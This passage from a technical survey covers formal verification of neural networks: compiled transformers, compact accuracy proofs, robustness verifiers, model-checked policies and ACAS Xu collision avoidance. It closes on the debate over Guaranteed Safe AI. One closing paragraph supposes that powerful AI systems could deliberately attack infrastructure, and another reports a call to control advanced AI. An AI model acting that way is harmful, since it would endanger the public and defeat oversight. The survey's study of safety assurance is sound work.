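| Object | Evidence on the 1,280 prompts |
|---|---|
| The three-connection circuit, with everything else set to zero | Proof in exact fractions |
| The full model with the program heads | Correct choice in every test run |
| The network before the programs were installed | No proof; 1,256 still correct after removing both original heads |

The last row shows that other parts of the network could already do most of the task, so the full model may reach its decision by a different method from the one in the proof.

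Rounding is unlikely to matter here, because the ordinary software's scores differ from the exact ones by at most 0.00000001, which is almost certainly far less than the gaps between the scores of the two quotation marks. Inputs outside the list matter more. Somani kept an artificial input of at most three symbols on which the solver had found the circuit wrong, so the circuit doesn't close quotation marks correctly in general.

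He also tested a weaker method that leaves the network unchanged and looks for a short program to describe it. One program agreed with a quote circuit on every example used to fit the program. The solver then found that they disagreed when the input was a double quotation mark between two exclamation marks.

Somani's results concern a calculation with actual weights on a fixed list of prompts, while Jiang and colleagues' results cover strings of any length but no weights. For a compiled transformer, Somani's approach is most useful as a guide to design. A compiler could install attention patterns as fixed programs from the start, and the network would have no existing behaviour to fall back on. The resulting network wouldn't be a standard transformer, so users couldn't run it in software that accepts only the standard design.

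### Proving a minimum accuracy

When a complete match is false or impractical to prove, a proof can still guarantee that the network is right on at least a certain share of its domain. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each has one layer with a single attention head, about 8,300 weights, and no feed-forward layers or normalisation. Running the models on all 64^4 inputs (about 16.8 million) showed an average accuracy of 99.92%.

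The researchers wanted proofs that needed much less computation, so they studied the weights and found that all the networks use the same method. The head attends more to larger numbers and copies whatever it attends to. On average, each number gets about 3.4 times as much attention as the number one below it. For the input 40, 39, 39, 39, the 40 therefore gets only about 53% of the attention, so inputs with several numbers close to the largest are the difficult ones.

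One proof uses the fact that attention calculates averages. To show that the network answers 40 for the input 12, 40, 7, 25, the proof only has to check simpler inputs that end in 25 and contain 40 and only one of 12 and 7. If the network is right on all of these, mixing 12 and 7 can't make it wrong. This reduces the number of cases from the order of 64⁴ to the order of 64³. If any of the simpler checks fails, the proof counts the original input as wrong, even though the network may get it right.

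| Proof | Guaranteed accuracy, average | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run every input | 99.92% | 140 trillion |
| Check the simpler inputs | 95.31% | 34 million |
| Use more knowledge of the weights to avoid 64³ cases | 70.2% | 2 million |
| The same, without a method for bounding sums | 34.9% | 2 million |

Running every input takes about four million times as many operations as the second proof, and the gap grows quickly with the length of the input. Going from four numbers to ten would multiply the operations by roughly 170 billion for running every input, and by about six for the second proof.

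The method for bounding sums makes a large difference in the last two rows. Suppose a score is the sum of two parts, y and −y + z, where y is between 0 and 10 and z is between −1 and 1. The y cancels, so the score is never below −1. A quick proof that minimizes each part separately gives 0 and −11, for a bound of −11, because it uses different values of y in the two parts. Moving the −y into the first part before minimizing gives the correct bound of −1 with almost no extra computation.

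A guarantee of 95.31% allows about 787,000 wrong answers, whereas the networks made about 13,000 on average. Twenty thousand random tests would give a much closer estimate of the accuracy, to within about 0.04 percentage points. But the proof based on simpler inputs lets a user tell whether a particular untested input is among those proved correct. Both accuracy figures assume that all inputs are equally likely.

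### Why shorter proofs guarantee less

To shorten the proofs further, Gross and colleagues replaced some of the weight matrices with simpler ones that capture their main pattern. The remaining differences were small and looked like random noise, but a proof has to cover the worst case, in which none of the errors cancel. If ten errors of size 1 have random signs, their sum is typically about 3, but the proof has to allow for 10. Multiplying several matrices together widens the gap between the worst case and the typical one. In one of the shortest proofs, the guaranteed accuracy fell to about 0.0003%.

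The researchers suspect that this problem will often have no short solution in trained networks. It should be smaller in compiled transformers, because their weights follow a known plan and contain little or no unexplained noise. Nobody appears to have tried compact proofs on a compiled transformer. Such proofs might suit a large compiled network that fails on a few rare inputs because of rounding, since a proof could cover the remaining inputs without running the network on each one.

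Other researchers have since extended the method to transformers trained on modular addition (addition that wraps around, as on a clock) and related algebraic operations. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) describes the method as a way to grade explanations of a network, since a more accurate explanation allows a tighter or shorter proof. *Interactions Between Crosscoder Features* (2026) identifies the need to write each proof by hand as the main obstacle to using the method on larger models. It explores whether a crosscoder, a second network trained to break a model's internal values into simpler features, could supply the structure for a proof.

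### How large a transformer general verifiers can handle

Other tools need no explanation of the network. A user supplies the weights and a property, and the tool tries to prove the property automatically. Most of these tools check local robustness, which means that small changes to a given input never change the answer.

Verification tools usually calculate a range for every value in the network. Attention makes this difficult because it multiplies one uncertain value by another. Suppose q and k are both between 0 and 1. Their product is at most q and also at most k. At q = 0.9 and k = 0.1, the product is 0.09, so the bound k is close and the bound q is far too high. At q = 0.1 and k = 0.9, the reverse is true. In *Precise Verification of Transformers through ReLU-Catalyzed Abstraction Refinement*, Liu, Zhang and Zhao (2026) combine the two kinds of bound instead of always using the same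 one. They tested their tool on ten sentiment classifiers, including TinyBERT, a smaller version of the language model BERT, with 140 checks for each. It gave tighter results than the previous best tool in most cases. If the ranges are too wide, however, such a tool reports a possible violation that may not exist. Liu and colleagues describe the verification of transformers as at a very early stage.

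Softmax causes similar problems. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi (2026), in *Vertex-Softmax*, found a fast way to calculate the exact minimum of a weighted softmax average when each score can vary independently within its own range. They used it on small networks that divide an image of a handwritten digit into 16 or 49 patches. The table shows the share of correctly classified images for which they proved that the answer stays the same when each pixel changes by up to 0.03.

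| Task | Standard method | With exact softmax bounds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 or 1, 16 patches | 20.3% | 77.8% |
| 0 or 1, 49 patches | 46.5% | 92.5% |
| All ten digits, 16 patches | 0.1% | 1.2% |

For all ten digits, the tool could therefore prove almost nothing, even with only 16 patches. Failing to prove robustness doesn't mean that a small change can alter the answer. More thorough methods, which split the problem into many smaller ones, took 268 to 395 seconds per case on selected small attention blocks. Rezazadeh and Gholami Davoodi say that exact methods do not scale to ordinary softmax attention. Their own proofs also assume exact arithmetic, although most of the results came from software that rounds.

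The wider field of neural network verification has an annual competition. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report on eight teams and 25 sets of benchmarks in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, and Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report on the following year's contest in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. But Jiang and colleagues point out that such work mostly concerns networks with a fixed number of inputs. *Can Graph Learning Learn Circuits?* (2026) reports that methods for proving facts about circuits still work only on small models. Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Mechanistic Interpretability*, prove statements about attention itself, such as which positions receive the most weight, but only for small changes around one input.

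Local robustness is also the wrong property for most questions about compiled transformers. In a Tracr network, each letter has its own direction, so replacing an a with a b changes one number from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1. A proof that allows each number to change by at most 0.03 therefore covers no other string. It would show only that small errors in the internal values can't change the answer for the string already tested.

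## Neural policies that act in an environment

A policy chooses an action for each state. When it controls something, each action changes the state it receives next, so one wrong action can affect later ones, whereas a network that adds numbers can get one sum wrong without affecting the next. Neither a high nor a low rate of agreement with a reference policy therefore shows whether a policy is safe.

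### One wrong step at a doorway

Suppose a robot has to leave a building with 10,000 possible positions through its only doorway. The reference policy always moves one step closer to the exit. The neural policy does the same except in the doorway, where it steps back, so the robot keeps stepping into the doorway and back and never leaves the building. The two policies agree on 99.99% of positions, and a test of 1,000 random positions has a 90% chance of missing the disagreement.

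If the neural policy is instead correct in the doorway and wrong at 6,000 positions in rooms the robot never enters, agreement falls to 40%, but every trip succeeds.

Testers could instead draw their test states from trips made by the reference policy, since every trip includes the doorway. Let ε be the probability that the two policies disagree in a state drawn at random from trips of T steps. Given the same chance events, both policies make the same trip until they first disagree, so the probability of any disagreement during a trip is at most Tε. If 20,000 independent tests find no mismatch, ε is at most 0.00015 at 95% confidence, which gives a bound of 0.15 for trips of 1,000 steps. After the first disagreement, the compiled policy may enter states that the reference never visits, so the tests provide no evidence about what happens next.

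### Calculating the probability of success

If somebody writes down how the environment behaves, a model checker can calculate the probability of success instead of estimating it from samples. This description is usually a Markov decision process (MDP), which lists the states, the starting state, the actions available in each state, and the probability of each next state after each action. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action.

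A robot at one end of an icy bridge can try to cross it or take a detour. Trying to cross leads to the goal with probability 0.8, to a collision with probability 0.1, and back to the start with probability 0.1. The detour leads to the goal with probability 0.95 and to a collision with probability 0.05. A policy picks one action in each state, which reduces the MDP to the induced chain, where each state has a single set of probabilities for the next state.

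The requirement might be "no collision until the goal". A run satisfies it if the robot reaches the goal at some point and has no collision before then. A robot that stands still forever has no collisions but fails the requirement. For the policy that crosses the bridge, let p be the probability of satisfying the requirement from the start. The goal counts as 1, a collision counts as 0, and sliding back gives the robot the same chance p again:

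p = 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 + 0.1 × p, so p = 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889.

The detour gives 0.95, the best any policy can achieve here. A larger chain has one equation for each state, and the model checker solves them together. It first has to find the states from which the robot can't reach the goal and set their probability to 0. For the robot stuck at the doorway, the equations require only that two positions have the same probability, so any shared value would satisfy them.

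### Policies written by a language model

Dennis Gross (2026), in *Weight-Space Programming of Policies and Their Verification via Model Checking*, applied this method to policy networks in which a language model wrote every weight. (He is not the Gross who worked on compact proofs.) The language model received the MDP, the requirement, a plain-language description and the network's shape. The networks can express rules exactly, using the same kinds of threshold and rule units as LM² and ALTA.

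The tool COOL-MC runs the network in the initial state, adds every state the chosen action can lead to, and does the same for each new state until it finds no more. The model checker Storm then calculates the probability that the resulting chain satisfies the requirement. Because COOL-MC runs the actual network in every reachable state, the result doesn't depend on an idealised version of it, although other hardware might round differently. Storm's calculation has a small numerical error, so Gross accepted any policy within 0.0001 of the best possible probability.

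| Task | States | Best possible probability |
|---|---|---|
| Cross a 4 × 4 grid of slippery ice without falling into a hole | 17 | 0.822 |
| Complete two taxi jobs without running out of fuel | 8,560 | 1 |
| Trade stocks until a capital of 5 has grown to 50 | 14,551 | 1 |

Two language models, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Kimi-K3.1-Pro, each wrote three policies for each task. All 18 policies reached the best possible probability before the language models received any feedback from Storm. An optimal policy isn't necessarily safe, since even the best possible policy on the ice fails 18% of the time.

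Two of the taxi policies chose a best action in only 39% of states, but they still completed both jobs with probability 1, because their wrong choices didn't affect the trip from the starting state. The networks sometimes choose an unavailable action, and COOL-MC then substitutes the first available one in alphabetical order. Storm's result covers the network and this rule together, so it applies to a deployed network only if the deployment uses the same rule.

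### When a repair breaks the requirement

Gross then added a safety requirement. Until the taxi has completed both jobs, it must never have fewer than 4 units of fuel while carrying a passenger. All six runs ended with a policy that satisfies this requirement with probability 1.

In one of these runs, the first network satisfied the requirement, although it chose a best action in only 37.9% of states. The procedure then gave the language model a sample of the states where the network was wrong, and the model edited the weights. Accuracy rose to 98.4%, but the edited network's errors, in at most about 110 states, were enough to make every trip fail, so the probability of satisfying the requirement fell from 1 to 0. Storm's check revealed the problem, and one round of feedback restored the probability to 1.

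Even 100% accuracy would not guarantee success. Gross counts an action as optimal if the policy could still achieve the best probability by acting well afterwards. In the building with the doorway, a step away from the exit can meet this definition, because the robot could still turn round and leave. A policy that stepped back and forth forever could choose an "optimal" action every time and never reach the exit.

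He also took the six taxi networks written for two jobs and checked them on three jobs. Four completed all three with probability 1, and the other two did so with probability 0. The first two jobs are the same in both versions, so the failures must come after the second job, in states that the two-job check did not cover.

These results cover only the states that the policy can reach from one starting state in the written model. If a road closure left the real taxi in a state that the model rules out, the policies with 39% accuracy would often choose badly, so their disagreements with the best actions are harmless only while the model is right. The language model also worked from the same MDP that Storm used for checking, so a mistake in the MDP would affect both the language model's output and Storm's check. The tasks and networks are also small, with at most 16,496 states and two hidden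 layers of 32 units.

### Compressing a table for aircraft

ACAS Xu is a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Once a second, it advises the aircraft to turn left or right, weakly or strongly, or reports "clear of conflict". Its developers modelled encounters as a kind of MDP and calculated a score for each of the five options in each state. The scores fill a table with 120 million grid points, which cover the distance between the aircraft, two angles, two speeds, the time until the aircraft lose vertical separation, and the previous advice. The table takes up more than 2 gigabytes, too much for certified aircraft computers.

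Julian, Kochenderfer and Owen (2018), in *Deep Neural Network Compression for Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems*, trained a 2.4-megabyte network to reproduce a table of scores. The table serves as the reference evaluator, and the researchers could compare the network with it at every grid point. The network gave different advice from the table at 2.02% of the points, or about 2.4 million.

Julian and colleagues also simulated 1.5 million encounters with noisy sensors. The probability of a near collision was 0.000155 with the table and 0.000127 with the network, so the network did slightly better even though it did not fully match the table. They attribute this to the network's output changing smoothly between grid points, where the table uses the nearest stored point.

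The large network took 50 times as long to run as the table, so they replaced it with 45 small ones, one for each combination of previous advice and vertical timing. They also revised the table and simulated 10 million encounters:

| System | Probability of a near collision |
|---|---|
| Revised table | 0.0001472 |
| First set of small networks | 0.0001846 |
| Final set of small networks | 0.0001451 |

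If every encounter counted equally, the table would have had 1,472 near collisions, the first set of networks 1,846 and the final set 1,451. The first set was clearly worse than the table. The final set had 21 fewer near collisions than the table, a difference well within what chance would produce. The final set improved on the first because of changes to the training data. For instance, the table contains a penalty that starts abruptly, which networks reproduce poorly, so the researchers removed it before training and added it to the networks' output afterwards.

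### What Reluplex proved

A network can have a low average collision rate and still give dangerous advice in particular encounters. *Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) therefore introduces an SMT solver for networks of this type and uses it to look for inputs that break stated rules.

Each small network has 300 units that either pass on their sum or output 0. If each unit were fixed as on or off, the solver would only have to solve linear equations, but there are 2^300 combinations. Reluplex starts by allowing units to break the on-or-off rule and repairs them one at a time. It considers a unit's two cases separately only if that unit has needed five repairs. Once it had split about a tenth of the units this way, it often didn't need to split the rest. If Reluplex finds no input that violates the property being checked, the property holds throughout the stated region, including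 between the table's grid points.

Katz and colleagues checked ten rules, some on many networks and some on one. Of the 171 combinations of rule and network, 130 ended in a proof, 36 in a counterexample and five in a timeout. They proved for 42 networks that, under the stated conditions, the advice is never "clear of conflict" when another aircraft is directly ahead. One counterexample was an input on which a network and the table disagreed, and the researchers planned to retrain that network.

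The other 35 counterexamples all broke the rule that "clear of conflict" should never be the worst-scored advice when the other aircraft is distant and slow. The researchers later reconsidered the rule and decided that this behaviour was acceptable, because the networks strongly favour repeating their previous advice.

Reluplex uses 64-bit floating-point arithmetic for speed. It monitors the rounding error and corrects it when it grows too large, but Katz and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't guarantee correct proofs. One rule took 50 hours to prove for a single network. The 2026 neural network verification competition still included the ten rules, and Ladner and colleagues report a limit of 116 seconds for each of the 186 cases.

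These rules apply only to single decisions. A policy that switched between a strong left and a strong right turn every second would always turn when another aircraft was directly ahead, but it would keep flying almost straight ahead.

### Working backwards from a collision

A proof that rules out collisions has to account for how the aircraft move and how the advice changes over time. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (2019) did this for two simplified open-source systems inspired by early ACAS X prototypes, one with horizontal advice and one with vertical advice, and found both safe. The ACAS Xu networks were harder to analyse, and *Safety Verification of Neural Network Controlled Systems* (2020) noted that there was still no proof that they prevent collisions from every starting state.

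Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, set out to provide one under very favourable assumptions. The sensors are perfect, the other aircraft flies straight at constant speed, and the drone follows all advice immediately. Their method rounds each state to a grid before the network receives it, then works backwards:

1. Divide all possible near collisions, in which the aircraft are less than 500 feet apart, into about 1.27 million groups.
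2. For each group and each possible turn, calculate where the aircraft were one second earlier.
3. Keep only the earlier states in which the networks would really have advised that turn.
4. Repeat until no earlier states remain or the aircraft are more than 60,760 feet apart, where the system isn't yet active.

If every group runs out of earlier states, the system with rounding is safe. But in less than a minute, the search usually found a path from a normal starting state to a near collision. When Bak and Tran replayed such cases on the original networks without rounding, the aircraft still came too close.

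In one case, a faster aircraft approaches from behind, and the drone is already moving out of its way when the networks turn the drone back into the aircraft's path. In another, the advice switches from weak left to strong right a few seconds before the near collision, as the angle to the other aircraft jumps from −180 to 180 degrees. These angles are the same direction but lie at opposite ends of the network's input range, and Bak and Tran think this jump probably caused the failure.

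Random simulation was much less effective at finding such cases. At the same altitude, 1.5 million simulated encounters produced about 17 near collisions on average. When altitude changed, the average was 0.07, so a test of that size would have about a 93% chance of finding none.

Bak and Tran proved safety for drone speeds between 1,000 and 1,200 feet per second. The proof took 32 minutes and applies only if the rounding step is part of the deployed system. It also checks the distance between the aircraft only once a second. If two aircraft fly head-on at 1,200 feet per second, the distance between them shrinks by 2,400 feet between checks, so they could pass through the 1,000-foot-wide danger zone undetected. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the method to continuous time.

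*Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024) checks whether a network always chooses an action that an earlier proof has shown to be safe for unlimited time. This avoids having to follow the aircraft second by second. For networks that give vertical advice, the method took 47 to 300 seconds to either prove safety or list all the counterexamples. Another control policy performed very well on average, but the method showed that unlikely winds made it unsafe in large parts of its input space.

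### Correcting the errors with a smaller table

A network doesn't have to match its reference everywhere if the surrounding software has a record of where it fails. In *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026) run a network on every grid point of the simplified horizontal and vertical systems and store its errors in a small table. The software checks this table first and uses the network only if the input isn't there. The combination matches the original table at every grid point.

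Their best networks were right on at least 97% of the points. Even with the stored corrections, the combined system was almost a thousand times smaller than the original table for horizontal advice and more than ten times smaller for vertical advice. However, the tables for the full ACAS X systems can be up to 10,000 times larger than the ones they compressed.

The same approach would work for any compiled transformer with few enough possible inputs to test them all. The histogram network that was wrong on 42 of 335,922 inputs would need a table with 42 entries.

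The guarantee does not hold between grid points, because the check covered only the points themselves. An earlier version of the method proved agreement over whole regions of the input space, but only for fixed speeds and aircraft already at the same altitude. Christensen and colleagues also treat the original table as correct by definition, so the combined system will reproduce the table's advice exactly, even if that advice leads to a collision.

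### Outside the written model

Proofs about policies depend on assumptions that the proofs can't establish. One is that the model describes the real environment accurately. If the real bridge causes a collision with probability 0.2 instead of 0.1, and the probability of success drops to 0.7, the robot's chance of reaching the goal safely is 0.7/0.9, or about 0.778. The model checker's answer of 0.889 would still be correct for the modeled bridge, but too high for the real one.

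Another assumption is that the policy receives the true state. If the taxi's fuel gauge reads one unit too high, the taxi can have 3 units of fuel while carrying a passenger, but the network receives a 4. Cedar's authorization engine likewise must rely on the application for facts about users. ACAS Xu allows for noisy sensors by averaging the scores over several possible states, but this requires a model of how the sensors err.

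The requirement may also be out of date, as Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention for tax schedules, or it may leave out something people care about. Gross first checked six taxi networks only for completing two jobs. Two of them were optimal for that requirement but turned out to be certain to break the fuel rule. The usual measure for collision-avoidance systems has a similar gap. It compares the number of near collisions with and without the system, but a system can reduce the total and still cause near collisions that would not otherwise have happened, as with the aircraft approaching from behind.

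Counterexamples depend less on these assumptions than proofs do, because a safety proof holds only if the model covers everything that can happen, while one run that could really occur is enough for a counterexample. Perfect sensors and an intruder that flies straight are too much to assume in a safety proof. But other aircraft do sometimes fly straight, so near collisions under these conditions are good evidence of a fault in the networks.

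### Guaranteed safe AI and its critics

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes a similar arrangement for AI systems in general. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a safety specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier shows that the system meets the specification in the world model. Gross's taxi is a small example, with the MDP as the world model, the fuel rule as the specification and Storm as the verifier.

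In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Zac Hatfield-Dodds criticises the proposal by Dalrymple and colleagues. He argues that it doesn't solve the problem and that "you've just moved it around a bit", because someone still has to show that the world model matches the world closely enough. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong. Dickson (2024) argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* that physics, chemistry and biology have nothing like a complete set of formal rules, and that even with such rules it would be very hard to get sufficiently accurate data about the world.

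*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, describes these two as the most substantive critiques in writing or on record. Defenders point out that the proposal doesn't always require a complete proof. A method that calculates a bound on the probability of harm can also count, if it is known how quickly the bound becomes accurate. They also argue that current engineering standards work well enough for today's human environment, but that powerful AI systems could attack infrastructure deliberately, and protection would then require guarantees against every attack open to a specified class of adversaries.

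Hatfield-Dodds's objection still applies to weaker verifiers, because a probability bound depends on the world model just as much as a proof does. The argument about adversaries explains why a guarantee would be valuable, but not how to get one, and a capable attacker would look for methods that the model leaves out. Still, moving the problem from the network to the world model can be progress. People can read the taxi's MDP and compare its probabilities with measurements, which they can't do with the weights of a large network. But the taxi moves on a 5 × 5 grid, and nobody has a model that complete of how a new molecule affects the human body.

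David Dalrymple has since become more pessimistic about the timing. In January 2026, Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* quoted him as saying that the science needed to rely on advanced AI systems is "just not likely to materialise in time given the economic pressure". He said the next best thing was to control the systems and limit the damage.

Dalrymple launched a research programme on guaranteed safety at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA). According to Nora Ammann's updated programme thesis in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the original plan from early 2024 was to show that advanced AI could bring economic benefits in business-critical and safety-critical fields. *Safeguarded AI* now describes a change of direction in response to the rapid advance of AI. The programme will build a broader set of mathematical tools for assurance and demonstrate them in cybersecurity. Dalrymple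 has moved to an advisory role, and Ammann has become programme director.

The critics' objection applies only partly to cybersecurity, because programming languages and processors, unlike human bodies, have written definitions. But those definitions can be wrong, as the PowerPC bugs in CompCert showed. An attacker may also exploit people or physical access, which a model of the software leaves out.
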